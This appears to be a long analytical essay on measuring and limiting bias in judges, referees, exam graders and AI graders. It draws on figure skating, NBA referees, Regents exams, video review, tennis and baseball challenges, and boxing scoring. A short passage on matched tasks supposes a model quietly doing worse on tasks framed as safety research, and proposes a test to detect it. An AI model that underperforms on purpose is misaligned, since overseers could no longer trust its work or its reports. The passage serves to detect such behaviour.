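When nine judges mark the same performance, its quality cannot explain why one of them scores it higher than the others. In Liu and Shen's skating data, judges' scores have a standard deviation of about 21 points across all free dances, but only about 3.7 points among judges scoring the same free dance. Comparing judges on the same performance removes the variation between performances, so detecting the same bias takes about one thirty-third as many performances.

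Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, reports that judges ranked compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, where the standard deviation measures how much judges usually disagree over a single performance. He adds that a bias that large can be detectable in as few as 20 to 25 performances. With 20 performances, the average has a standard error of about 1/√20, or 0.22, so a bias of 0.45 is about two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But if the true bias is right at the threshold, the estimate will fall below it about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, an investigator would need about 40 performances.

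This method measures only how far a judge's marks differ from the other judges' marks. Suppose a judge from the skater's country adds 0.5 points and, because of vote trading, each of the other judges adds 0.2. The comparison will show a bias of 0.3, even though every judge raised the skater's score. For the same reason, comparing several AI graders with each other would not reveal a bias they all share.

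The method also requires knowing which judge gave each mark. After the 2002 Olympic scandal, the ISU stopped publishing this information, hoping to make secret deals between judges harder to enforce. Zitzewitz then had to compare skaters' overall scores with and without a compatriot on the panel, and this comparison cannot separate a judge's favouritism from vote trading. The advantage of having a compatriot judge was about 20 percent larger after the change, but the increase was not statistically significant. A developer who saves only the average of several AI graders' scores creates the same problem.

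### Referees assigned almost at random

Basketball has no panel of judges scoring the same play independently, so in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, the economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers compared the fouls that different three-referee crews called on the same players. They relied on the league assigning crews without regard to the players' race, so that the racial make-up of the crews a player faced would not depend on how he played.

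*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) summarises the results for the seasons that began from 1991 to 2002. The researchers classified everyone as black or not black. Players received 0.182 more fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a game, when all three referees were of the other race than when all three were of their own. This difference was about 4 percent of the average of 4.46 fouls.

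The test allows for black and white players committing fouls at different rates, and for some referees being stricter than others. It detects bias only if the gap between black and white players' foul rates changes with the racial makeup of the crew. In the seasons from 2003 to 2006, for example, crews with no white referees called 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes on white players and 4.40 on black players, a gap of 0.73. With three white referees, the figures were 4.67 and 4.23, so the gap narrowed by 0.29 to 0.44. This pattern could arise because referees are harsher on players of the other race or because they are more lenient on players of their own, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

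Detecting such a small bias took a lot of data. The original study had 259,014 observations, each covering one player in one game. Its standard error of 0.062 implies that a study needs about 240,000 observations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of 0.182 fouls. The skating comparison needs only dozens of performances because the bias was much larger relative to the random variation and every panel with a compatriot judge provides a direct comparison. Many basketball crews include referees of both races, so they provide only a partial comparison.

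### The league's reply

The NBA hired the Segal Company, a consulting firm, to study about 148,000 calls from November 2004 to January 2007. Unlike the public box scores that Price and Wolfers had used, the league's data recorded which referee made each call. Segal argued, fairly, that results for whole crews cannot show how individual referees behave.

Segal's main argument was much weaker. It relied on a model that predicted a player's foul count from the past averages of the player, the team, the referee and the venue. The model explained 14 percent of the variation both with and without race, so Segal concluded that race had no material effect.

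But a bias as large as the one Price and Wolfers found would barely change this figure. Foul rates in their data had a standard deviation of 3.34. Even if half of the observations came from crews all of the player's own race and half from crews all of the other race, a difference of 0.182 fouls would explain only (0.091/3.34)², or about 0.07 percent, of the variation, raising the share explained from 14 to 14.07 percent. So checking whether a factor helps predict individual outcomes is a poor way to test whether it systematically favours one side.

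Segal also found no material difference in the accuracy of calls between racial combinations of referee and player. This finding is more relevant, but it covers only the calls that referees made. A referee who overlooked fouls by players of one race could still be right on every call he made. This seems to matter, because most of the mistakes found in the later reviews of the last two minutes of games were violations that referees had not called.

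Wolfers (2007), in *Understanding the NBA Analysis*, replied that the league's own statistical output contradicted its conclusion. Of the three relevant models, two showed a statistically significant own-race bias, and the third did not allow for differences in playing style. Wolfers could not check the underlying data. According to CBS News' *Study On Race Calls Foul On NBA Referees*, the league refused to share it, citing a confidentiality agreement with the referees. The New York Times had asked three academics to review both studies, according to a later account in Time by one of them. CBS News reported that they found Price and Wolfers' argument stronger.

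### What happened after the publicity

The study made the front page of the New York Times in May 2007, and star players and the league's commissioner discussed it publicly. Pope and colleagues used new data to test whether referees changed afterward. In the seasons that began from 2003 to 2006, after the original data but before the publicity, the bias was 0.230 fouls per 48 minutes. In the next four seasons, it was −0.0002.

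The result for 2003 to 2006 is good evidence that the original finding was not due to chance. The data from those years showed a slightly larger bias, even though the sample was so much smaller that it gave only about an even chance of detecting a bias of the original size.

The evidence that the bias disappeared is weaker. The estimate for the later seasons has a standard error of 0.089, so the data are still consistent with a bias of up to about 0.17 fouls. The fall of 0.230 is significant only at the 10 percent level, because the estimates for both periods contain random error. However, Pope and colleagues found a statistically significant shift in 2007 when they estimated the bias for each year and tested for a break.

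The researchers think that referees changed their behaviour once they knew about the bias, and they found little evidence for the obvious other explanations. Of the 66 referees who had worked at least 100 games in the earlier period, 11 stopped or worked far fewer games afterwards, but those 11 had not been more biased than the rest. New referees were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of racially mixed crews fell slightly after 2007. League officials told the researchers that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. Still, comparing one group before and after an event cannot rule out the effects of other changes at about the same time.

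### Marks that pile up above a pass line

When an exam has a pass mark, investigators can look for too many scores just above it and too few just below. This method, called a bunching test, assumes only that scores would otherwise form a smooth curve, so it doesn't need a second grader or a measure of each student's true ability.

New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate from high school, had important cutoffs at 55 and 65 out of 100. Teachers marked the exams at the students' own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1,629,910 exams taken between 2003/04 and 2009/10. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs and used it to predict how many exams should have fallen near each cutoff. They compared this prediction with the actual scores to count how many fewer exams fell just below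 each cutoff and how many more fell at or just above it.

Their estimates imply that teachers raised about 44 percent of the scores that would have fallen just short, or roughly 6 percent of all scores. According to Andrews (2016), students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the English exam and 14 times as likely on the history exam. If the two scores would normally be equally common, fewer than 20 exams scored 64 or 65 would be enough to detect a ratio of five to one.

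A peak in the scores can also come from the way raw points are converted to scores, without any bias in the grading. In one biology exam in June 2004, 1,820 students scored 77, while 915 scored 76 and 917 scored 78, because two raw point totals converted to 77 and only one converted to each neighbouring score. Dee and colleagues corrected for this. They also noted that only graders had the conversion charts, so students could hardly aim for exactly 65. The bunching near the cutoffs fell by about 80 percent in 2011, when the state stopped schools from re-marking exams that had narrowly failed, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

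Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found similar bunching around grade boundaries in Sweden. Dee and colleagues report that, in the Swedish study, students whose scores teachers had raised later completed an extra six months to a year of education. In New York, a raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. A mark or two can therefore matter a great deal to the student while barely changing the average score.

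Black and Hispanic students in New York received more of these raised scores, mainly because more of them scored near a cutoff. The difference largely disappeared among students with scores in that range. If teachers help everyone who narrowly fails, one group can benefit more without any teacher favouring it.

Bunching appears when a grader adjusts marks because of the pass line, but not when a grader adds the same amount to every mark. If a teacher gave every student three extra points, the whole curve would move up and there would be no gap below 65. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this kind of bias from differences in ability. For an AI grader with a pass mark, an investigator could also have it mark the same answers with and without being told where the line is.

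### Why a test can name the wrong judge

Liu and Shen found strategic favouritism among skating judges as a group. They also produced an estimate for each judge, but they declined to list or rank the most biased individuals and warned readers not to use the estimates as evidence against anyone.

When many judges are tested, some fair ones will be flagged by chance. Testing 620 fair judges at the 5 percent level, for example, would flag about 31 of them. A stricter threshold would flag fewer fair judges, but a biased judge's chance of being caught would then depend more on how often they work.

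Suppose one judge has the average bias of 0.45 standard deviations and has marked 100 compatriots, while another is twice as biased but has marked only ten. The first judge's estimate will typically be 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the second's 2.8. A threshold strict enough for 620 tests is about 3.9 standard errors, which would catch the less biased judge and miss the other. Liu and Shen note that in their data, such a procedure would tend to single out judges who sit on more panels and come from larger federations.

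Ranking judges by their estimated bias has the opposite problem, because the highest and lowest estimates tend to belong to judges with very little data. Liu and Shen warn that the estimates are unstable for judges who seldom appear in their data. One remedy is partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards the group's average, and further when it is based on less data. This makes the estimates more reliable on average, but it cannot show whether a judge who has marked only a few compatriots is fair.

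A developer testing an AI grader can avoid much of this problem by giving it more cases to mark. But the problem returns if the developer tests many graders for many biases and reports only the striking results.

### Grading the same case again

An investigator can have an AI grader judge the same case twice with one detail changed. Suppose a famous company's name adds 0.1 to the score of whichever answer carries it. The investigator shows the grader two answers with the name on one, then moves the name to the other. A grader without random errors will change its verdict only in near-ties, which make up about 8 percent of pairs.

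If the grader always repeats its verdicts when nothing changes, a single reversal proves that the name affected that comparison. Testing 36 pairs gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one reversal. Showing that the name generally helps an answer takes about six reversals in the same direction, which requires testing about 75 pairs. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one needs no independent measure of quality, because the reversals show which pairs the grader found nearly tied.

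Mistakes that the grader repeats every time do little harm to this test, because they affect both verdicts in a pair equally. Errors that vary from run to run do more harm. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 20 percent of verdicts will change even when the name has no effect, and the investigator will need about 315 pairs, or 630 verdicts. That is still fewer than half of the 1,500 verdicts needed without rerunning.

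The result is easiest to interpret when the change doesn't alter the answers themselves, such as moving a name or swapping their order. Changing the formatting may make an answer easier to read, so a grader that prefers it isn't necessarily biased. Changing the author requires finding another answer of the same quality, so researchers studying self-preference have used pairs of equal quality.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs of texts that a fair grader should call a tie and gave them to five AI graders. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. The share of verdicts for the formatted version exceeded the share for the plain one by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o.

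To check whether the formatted answers were better, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five AI graders preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to measure exactly how much people favor formatting, but enough to suggest that the most extreme AI graders favor it far more.

Soumik's conclusion that position bias was negligible is less convincing because it is based on 50 pairs of identical answers, where the difference between the positions was never more than 4 percentage points, or two verdicts. Gondara and colleagues found that a grader can recognise identical answers as a tie and still favour one position when the answers differ. A test needs pairs of different answers that are equal in quality and hard to choose between.

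Reruns also reveal only the biases that an investigator thinks to test for. Before OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, few people would have compared the same answers with and without goblins.

### Statistical models of grader bias

A statistical model can estimate bias from many verdicts at once, even when no single pair provides a clear test. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show how comparing two answers in both orders separates a grader's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. They use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing answer A divided by the chance of choosing answer B. If θ stands for the preference for A and β for the preference for the first position, then:

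log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with A second = 2θ − 2β

Suppose a grader chooses A 80 percent of the time when it comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so θ is 0.45 and β is 0.25. The grader prefers A, but also prefers whatever comes first. If A always came first, an investigator could estimate only the sum of θ and β.

Zhang and colleagues also show why graders should be able to declare ties. If a grader has to choose and picks A in 55 percent of cases, A may be better in all of them, or A may be better in only 35 percent and B in 45 percent, with the grader giving A the remaining 20 percent, which are ties. B would then be the better model, but forced choices alone could not reveal it. Allowing ties helps only if the grader uses them honestly, so Zhang and colleagues combine the AI verdicts with human ones.

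*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical models for a wider range of questions. In these models, each score is the sum of several effects, such as the grader's strictness, the answering model's quality and the answer's length. To test for self-preference, the researchers add an effect for a particular grader marking a particular model. If an AI grader scores its own answers one point above a rival's, while other graders see a difference of half a point, the extra half point is the estimated self-preference. Price and Wolfers used the same logic for black and white players and crews. The method has the same weakness as comparing judges on a panel, because a bias that every grader shares looks like quality.

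These models estimate how uncertain each effect is, which helps distinguish a small bias from one that the sample is too small to measure well. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing in advance a range of effects too small to matter. An investigator can call the bias negligible only if the whole plausible range of the estimate falls inside those limits. By that standard, the NBA data after 2007 would not show that racial bias had become negligible, since they are consistent with a bias nearly as large as the original one. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated their models on simulated data, so their examples are not evidence about real graders.

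Testing whether bias is larger in close cases takes more data than testing whether it exists. If half of the cases are close and half are clear, the difference between the two bias estimates has about twice the standard error of the overall estimate, because each half has fewer cases and the difference combines the errors of both. Detecting a difference as large as the overall bias therefore takes about four times as many cases. For the grader with a bias of 0.1 and no independent measure of quality, the test would take thousands of comparisons.

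### Comparing matched tasks

Matched cases could also reveal hidden bias in a model's own work. Suppose a developer gives a model similar coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10 percent of the graded items under the first description and 16 percent under the second. If another model did equally well on both sets, the gap would be less likely to come from the safety tasks being harder.

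Someone who read the attempts one at a time could easily miss this gap, because the model would leave 84 percent of the items incomplete even under the more favourable description. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 490 items under each description if the items were independent. Items from the same task probably succeed or fail together, so a real test would need more.

Such a gap would not show that the model also grades other models' work unfairly. To test for that, an investigator could have the model grade identical answers under both descriptions.

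## Does reviewing or automating calls remove the bias?

Finding a bias does not remove it. Sports leagues have tried reviewing officials' calls after the event, correcting clear mistakes during play, letting players challenge calls, and having a machine make the calls. These methods leave officials different amounts of discretion.

| Design | Example | What officials still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Checks after the event | Cameras that grade baseball umpires | Every call, and the result stands |
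| Review of clear errors | Video review in soccer | Disputable calls, and any kind of decision the review does not cover |
| Challenges by players | Tennis from 2006, Major League Baseball from 2026 | Every call that nobody challenges |
| Full automation | Korean baseball from 2024 | Nothing that the machine measures |

Checks after the event work only if officials care about their ratings. Parsons and colleagues found less racial bias in ballparks where cameras graded the umpires, but later studies had trouble finding the bias at all. According to Lee and colleagues, John Charles Bradbury found some evidence that the cameras made umpires more diligent, but emphasised that umpires were already responding to the league's instructions. In figure skating, judges' extra marks for compatriots fell as reviews became stricter, but the smaller penalty they gave their compatriots' rivals did not.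 Officials may therefore keep the parts of a bias that reviewers do not look for.

### What a "clear and obvious" standard leaves alone

In soccer, video assistant referees watch replays and alert the referee to possible mistakes. European leagues began using them in 2017, for decisions about goals, penalties, direct red cards and mistaken identity. They are meant to correct only "clear and obvious" errors. If a tackle could reasonably be judged either way, the referee's first decision stands.

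Under this standard, reviewers will not correct most of the results that a small bias changes. The grader described earlier, with a bias of 0.1 and no random errors, changes 4 percent of results, all with a quality gap below 0.1. A reviewer who corrects only errors larger than 0.2 will correct none of them.

Review removes more of the bias's effect if the grader also makes random errors, because the bias then changes some decisions in cases with larger gaps. The table assumes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

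| Errors the reviewer corrects | Average quality lost per decision | Extra results for the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 3.6% |
| Larger than 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.6% |
| Larger than 0.2 | 0.006 | 1.2% |

Correcting the errors larger than 0.5 recovers more than 40 percent of the lost quality but removes only about a quarter of the favoured side's advantage. A league could therefore report a large improvement in accuracy while most of the favouritism remained.

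Cricket applies a similar standard with an exact limit. When a ball hits a batter's leg, the umpire may have to decide whether it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind the batter. If a team asks for a review, a tracking system projects the ball's path. If the projection shows less than half of the ball hitting the stumps, the original decision stands, a result known as "umpire's call". Within this band, which is about 3.6 centimetres wide, or half the width of the ball, two identical deliveries can have opposite results. The rule allows for error in the projection, but it also preserves any bias in the umpire's calls inside the band.

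### Did video review reduce home bias in soccer?

Video review made soccer decisions more accurate. *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage* (Rogerson, Knight and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 2,195 matches in which accuracy rose from 92.1 to 98.3 percent. The effect of video review on home bias is harder to measure.

The most informative study, *Judging Under Public Pressure* (Cohen, Neeman and Auferoth, 2021), separates the decisions that video officials may review from those they may not. It compared German matches played before video review, with video review and crowds, and with video review but almost no spectators. Errors about goals and penalties did not favour the home team in any of the three periods, so video review had no home bias to remove from those decisions. Referees gave visiting teams more yellow cards, which video officials were not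 allowed to check. That difference persisted under video review but disappeared when there were almost no spectators.

Dohmen's older German data showed a home advantage in disputable penalties. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding because they counted only errors that replays could establish, which excludes disputable penalties. The yellow cards are weaker evidence of bias because they also depend on how the players behave.

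Cohen and colleagues also found that referees gave visitors more yellow cards after wrongly denying the home team a goal or penalty. Referees compensated more in important matches and when the score was close at the time of the error. They also compensated more after video review began, perhaps because a mistake looks worse when the referee could have corrected it. Reviewing one kind of decision may therefore increase the bias in another.

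Studies of match results found that video review changed home advantage little. Abbate, Cross and Uhrig (2025), in *Video assistant referee and home field advantage*, used the different times at which the top leagues of 16 countries adopted video review to estimate its effect on home advantage. The effect was negligible, and they suggest that the limited scope of a review can make it less effective. Holder et al. found small or no changes in Germany and Italy and concluded that home advantage comes from something other than referees.

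Match results are too variable to support that conclusion. Rogerson and colleagues compared 9,076 matches from seasons before and after video review in 20 competitions. In the club competitions, the home team's average lead fell by 0.02 goals per match. Based on their test statistic, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.06. If referees had been giving home teams five undeserved penalties per 100 matches, ending that would lower the home team's lead by only about 0.04 goals, and the study would probably not have detected a change that small.

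Studies of referees' decisions avoid some of this problem. Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023), in *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate*, examined cards and penalties in 2,279 Brazilian matches and found that referee bias shrank with video review but did not disappear. But their three seasons with video review include many pandemic matches without spectators, which may explain part of the decrease.

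Video review also gives some discretion to the official who decides what the referee should look at again. Psychologists at the University of Bradford studied 1,520 English Premier League matches, in which referees went to the pitch-side monitor 250 times and changed their decision all but 12 times. Nine of the 12 decisions they kept favoured the home team, and the researchers wondered whether being near the home fans had influenced the referees, but chance alone would produce nine or more about 7 percent of the time. The video official's choice of incidents matters much more, because referees who went to the monitor nearly always reversed their decision.

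### Tennis officials made different mistakes

Since 2006, players at many tennis tournaments have been able to challenge a limited number of calls. The Hawk-Eye camera system then determines where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Tennis has no protected band around the line, so the system's result is final however close the ball was.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how officials responded, using data on 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in every match, so the researchers could also identify mistakes that nobody challenged.

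Officials called more close balls in once players could challenge. Without challenges, they wrongly called in about 25 percent of the balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. With challenges, that share was 8.6 percentage points higher, and the share of equally close balls inside the line that they wrongly called out was 4.1 points lower. The shift helped whoever had just hit the ball, so it did not favour one player over the other.

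Officials may have shifted towards calling balls in to avoid an awkward decision. A mistaken "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye shows the ball was in, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the challenger usually wins the point. Fear of correction alone would not explain the shift, because mistaken "in" calls were more likely to be reversed. Among balls within 100 millimetres of the line, challenges corrected 34 percent of mistaken "in" calls and only 22 percent of mistaken "out" calls.

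Most of the matches without challenges came from earlier tournaments, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both groups, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. But they found that after a public reversal, officials tended to avoid repeating that mistake later in the same match, which supports the view that the officials were responding to the challenges.

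Officials did not generally become careless when their calls could be challenged. Their initial calls within 100 millimetres of the line were slightly more accurate with challenges, though the difference could be due to chance. The exception was serves within 20 millimetres of the line, where their error rate was 7 percentage points higher.

Challenges left most mistakes uncorrected. Out of every 100 calls within 100 millimetres of the line, officials initially got about 12.5 wrong, and players' challenges reduced that to 9.

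### Baseball players choose which calls the machine sees

Major League Baseball's challenge system also covers borderline calls, and lets the batter, pitcher or catcher decide whether to challenge. Lee and colleagues examined the 8,447 challenges made from the start of the 2026 season to 24 August. Camera review overturned 53.6 percent of the calls. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports a figure of 54 percent for the whole season.

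Umpires' strike zone moved closer to the machine's than the trend of the previous 11 seasons predicted, especially at the bottom and the outside edge. Their precision in applying the zone kept improving, but only in line with its earlier trend. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 25 percent of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 42 percent. The share of pitches just inside the zone that they called balls stayed at about 15 percent.

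Challenges may not have caused all of this, because the league redefined the strike zone at the same time. Some of the earlier strikes outside the machine's zone may have been correct under the old definition.

After the cameras changed a single call from ball to strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The estimated response to a change from strike to ball was too uncertain to show an effect. Lee and colleagues detected no effect of either correction in the umpire's next game.

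The count also continued to affect calls. The zone shrank at both 3–0 and 0–2, which brought it closer to the machine's at 3–0 but could move it further away at 0–2, where it was already too small. Umpires' treatment of famous and less famous batters differed much less than before, and there was weaker evidence of the same change for pitchers. A challenge system would ideally narrow this gap, but the new zone definition was introduced too close in time to tell which was responsible.

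The league chose to preserve one context effect, catchers' framing. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed league executives and fans about the system's development. Many people in baseball value framing and worried that full automation would end it. In a league survey, 54 percent of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38 percent preferred umpires alone, and 8 percent wanted a machine to make every call.

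Challenges leave many mistakes uncorrected. Wang and colleagues cite one website's count that individual umpires got 91 to 96 percent of calls right in 2025. Umpires rule on about 150 pitches per game, so those rates imply roughly 6 to 14 mistakes. Successful challenges in 2026 corrected an average of 2.3 per game.

Teams that still had challenges left often let even large errors stand. When the umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it 19 to 30 percent of the time, and the fielding side 31 to 65 percent. Players cannot see the camera measurements when they decide whether to challenge. Lee and colleagues found that challenges followed the information available to players much more closely than the pitch's exact location.

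Players may also save a challenge for a more valuable call, or misjudge when to use one. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes how Starling Marte of Kansas City took a called third strike with two runners on base. Tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge, and the inning ended. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati won a challenge on the first pitch with nobody on base. A team's success rate counts Lowe's challenge but not Marte's missed opportunity, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the system prevented.

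Unequal use of challenges can itself create an advantage. Blum reported that catchers were far more successful than batters, so the fielding side more often gets wrong calls against it corrected, although every team spends half the game in the field. Blum also reported an estimate that Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season while Cleveland lost 13.4. That 30-run difference is probably partly luck, but it is large compared with the one run per season that a star batter gained from Korean umpires' favouritism.

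### A machine's rule also has winners and losers

In Korean baseball, where a machine calls every pitch, the effects of the count and the catcher on calls largely disappeared, and favouritism towards stars probably did too. People still had to decide what the machine would count as a strike.

Major League Baseball spent seven years on that decision, although its rulebook already defined the strike zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate. A pitch is a strike if it touches any part of that space. When the league tested a machine with this rule in 2019, players complained about strikes called on curveballs that dropped through a small part of the zone. Umpires had normally called those pitches balls. The league eventually replaced the space with a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, partly because umpires warned that nobody would accept some of the machine's strikes. The final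 rule therefore preserved the umpires' habit, which had helped batters against curveball pitchers.

The league also had to choose the height of the zone, since measuring pitches could not show which height was right. The rulebook defines it by the batter's stance, but the cameras could not measure that reliably, so the league used standing height instead. Crouching therefore no longer lowers a batter's zone. The league tested upper limits from 51 to 56 percent of the batter's height, a range of about nine centimetres for a batter 182 centimetres tall. It wanted fewer strikeouts and fewer walks, but found that a smaller zone reduced strikeouts and increased walks.

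A fixed rule affects some players more than others, even though it applies to everyone. The Korean machine, for example, called more high strikes against tall batters. These effects are easier to find and debate than those of an umpire's habits, because the league can publish the rule and calculate its consequences in advance. They are also harder to avoid, because the machine applies the rule to every pitch.

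Judging in gymnastics is only partly automated. A system from the Japanese company Fujitsu tracks a gymnast's body and helps judges check which moves the gymnast completed and at what angles. Human judges still decide the score, including how much a routine's artistry is worth, which can't be determined from measured angles.

### Checking an AI grader's verdicts

A developer who has people check a sample of an AI grader's verdicts for obvious mistakes is applying soccer's standard. If the grader has a bias of 0.1 and makes no random errors, a sample of 200 verdicts will contain about eight that the bias changed. The two answers in each of those cases were almost equally good, so none of the eight will look like an obvious mistake, and the developer could check thousands more verdicts without finding anything wrong.

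Near-ties need a different kind of check. Reviewers could judge a sample of close pairs without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing which model wrote each answer. The developer would then look at which model the grader favored when it disagreed with the reviewers. If they disagreed on 30 pairs and the grader chose the same model in 24 of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation, even if each verdict was defensible. The reviewers could be the biased ones, so the developer would need further testing to explain the difference.

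Choosing which pairs count as close is difficult because a grader can be confident and still biased, as the order swaps by Shaik and colleagues suggested. If a developer sends people only the cases in which the grader seems unsure, reviewers could miss these biased decisions. Sending them a random sample of the remaining cases as well would help catch such errors.

Relying on complaints would create the same problem as challenges in baseball. Suppose the operator of a public ranking rechecks a verdict only when a model's developer objects. A developer with more staff to check its results would get more of the errors against it corrected, while errors in its favour would stand unless a rival noticed them. Even if the original grader were fair, the corrected ranking would favour the developer that complained most.

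The tennis results suggest a risk in using corrections to train the grader. An AI grader does not feel the embarrassment at being overruled that may have motivated the officials, but training can produce a similar shift if it penalises only the errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers notice when the grader rewards a wrong answer but seldom when it marks down a good one, the grader could reduce its penalties by becoming stricter. A developer would need to count both kinds of error before and after training, including errors in cases the reviewers did not choose.

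Having a program make some of an AI grader's decisions would remove the grader's discretion over them, as automation did in Korea. A word limit, for instance, applies equally to a famous company's model and an unknown one. But it also favours models that already write briefly, and penalises long answers even when the question requires them. Before adopting such a rule, a developer could apply it to old answers and see which models gain or lose.

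## Which scoring and panel rules limit a biased grader?

Reviews and challenges correct calls one at a time, but the rule that combines several judges' marks into a result can also limit a biased judge in advance. The simplest such rule, a plain average, reduces each judge's influence but sets no limit on how far one judge can move the result. If one judge in nine adds 2 points to a skater's score, the average rises by only 0.22 points, but if that judge adds 40 points, it rises by 4.44.

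A trimmed mean and a median, which is the middle mark, both limit how far one biased judge can move the score. Suppose nine judges would give 80, 81, 82 and so on up to 88 if they were all fair, but the judge who would have given 84 is biased.

| Points the judge adds | Average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.00 | 84.00 | 84 |
| 2 | 84.22 | 84.29 | 85 |
| 10 | 85.11 | 84.57 | 85 |
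| 40 | 88.44 | 84.57 | 85 |

Once the judge's mark is the highest on the panel, raising it further doesn't change the trimmed mean or the median. But a bias of 2 points moves the trimmed mean slightly more than it moves the average, because the judge's mark of 86 is not the highest and so counts as one of seven marks instead of one of nine.

### Why trimming removes so little

Liu and Shen calculated how much of a skating judge's bias remains after trimming. In their model, each honest mark equals the quality of the performance plus an independent random error, and one of the nine judges adds extra points to a compatriot's mark.

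Without a premium, every judge has a 2 in 9 chance of giving the highest or lowest mark, which the rule drops. The rest of the time, the mark counts for a seventh of the result. Its average influence is therefore 7/9 × 1/7, or one-ninth, the same as in a plain average. As the premium grows, the judge's mark is more likely to be the highest. Each small further increase then raises the trimmed mean, on average, by:

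(1 − chance of being highest − chance of being lowest) / 7

When a panel drops its highest and lowest marks, the effect of increasing a biased judge's premium falls slowly as the premium grows. Even when the premium equals the standard deviation of the honest marks, the judge gives the highest mark only about 36 percent of the time and the lowest about 2 percent, so a further increase still has 80 percent of the effect it would have on a plain average.

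Trimming leaves about 97 percent of the bias of a judge with the median premium in Liu and Shen's data, and 87.5 percent of the bias of a judge more biased than 95 percent of the others. The model trims judges' total scores, while the ISU trims the marks for each move and component separately. But both methods gave the same medallists in all four individual events in Milan.

The same model predicts the effect of using a median. All figures in the table are in standard deviations of honest marks for one performance.

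| Bias of one judge in nine | Effect on the average | Effect on the trimmed mean | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.170 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.203 | 0.153 |

A median protects better than an average against a judge whose scores are far out of line, but it gives hardly any protection against a typical bias. It also uses less of the information in the scores. With nine judges, its random error is about 22 percent larger than that of an average, so honest disagreement would decide more close contests.

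Whole-number marks also make a median unstable. If nine judges give 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5, the median is 3. If one judge changes a 3 to a 2, the median falls to 2, while the trimmed mean falls only from 2.57 to 2.43.

A median also gives little protection against a biased majority. Before 2002, figure skating effectively used a median ranking, so a skater whom five of nine judges ranked first would win even if the other four ranked that skater last. Zitzewitz notes that this rule protects against manipulation by a minority of judges but may encourage manipulation by a majority. At the 2002 Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put the Russian pair first. Under a trimmed mean, at least three of the other four judges' marks would still have counted.

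After that scandal, the ISU began dropping some marks at random and using a trimmed mean of the rest. With twelve judges, it discarded three marks at random and trimmed the other nine. The ISU argued that corrupt judges would now need a larger group to be sure of success. But random dropping does not reduce one judge's average influence, because a mark survives the draw three times in four and is then one of nine marks instead of one of twelve. The draw also adds luck to the results. According to Zitzewitz, John Emerson found that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if the ISU had kept all the marks.

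### Counting boxing judges' votes round by round

In a 12-round title fight, three judges each decide who won every round. Each judge's vote goes to the boxer who won more rounds on their card, and two votes win the fight. Baumann and Singleton (2024), in *They were robbed!*, point out that a biased judge needs to give the boxer they favour only seven rounds, and can choose the seven where that score looks least wrong. If that boxer deserved five rounds, the judge has to misscore only two.

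One proposal for boxing is to have a majority of judges decide each round and a majority of rounds decide the fight. If a biased judge gave a boxer a round he didn't deserve, it would count only if another judge also gave him that round. The biased judge would have to award more undeserved rounds to have the same effect, and would risk more criticism by doing so.

In the paper's main simulation, each judge misreads 10 percent of rounds, and one judge favours the boxer in the blue corner. That judge weighs the value of a blue win against the criticism for wrongly scored rounds. When each boxer deserved six rounds, blue won 47.0 percent of fights under the current rule and red won 11.2 percent, with the rest drawn. Under the proposed rule, the paper reports 13.4 percent for blue and 19.3 percent for red. A judge who favours blue should not make red more likely to win, so these two figures may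 be swapped. Either way, blue's chance of winning would fall by more than half.

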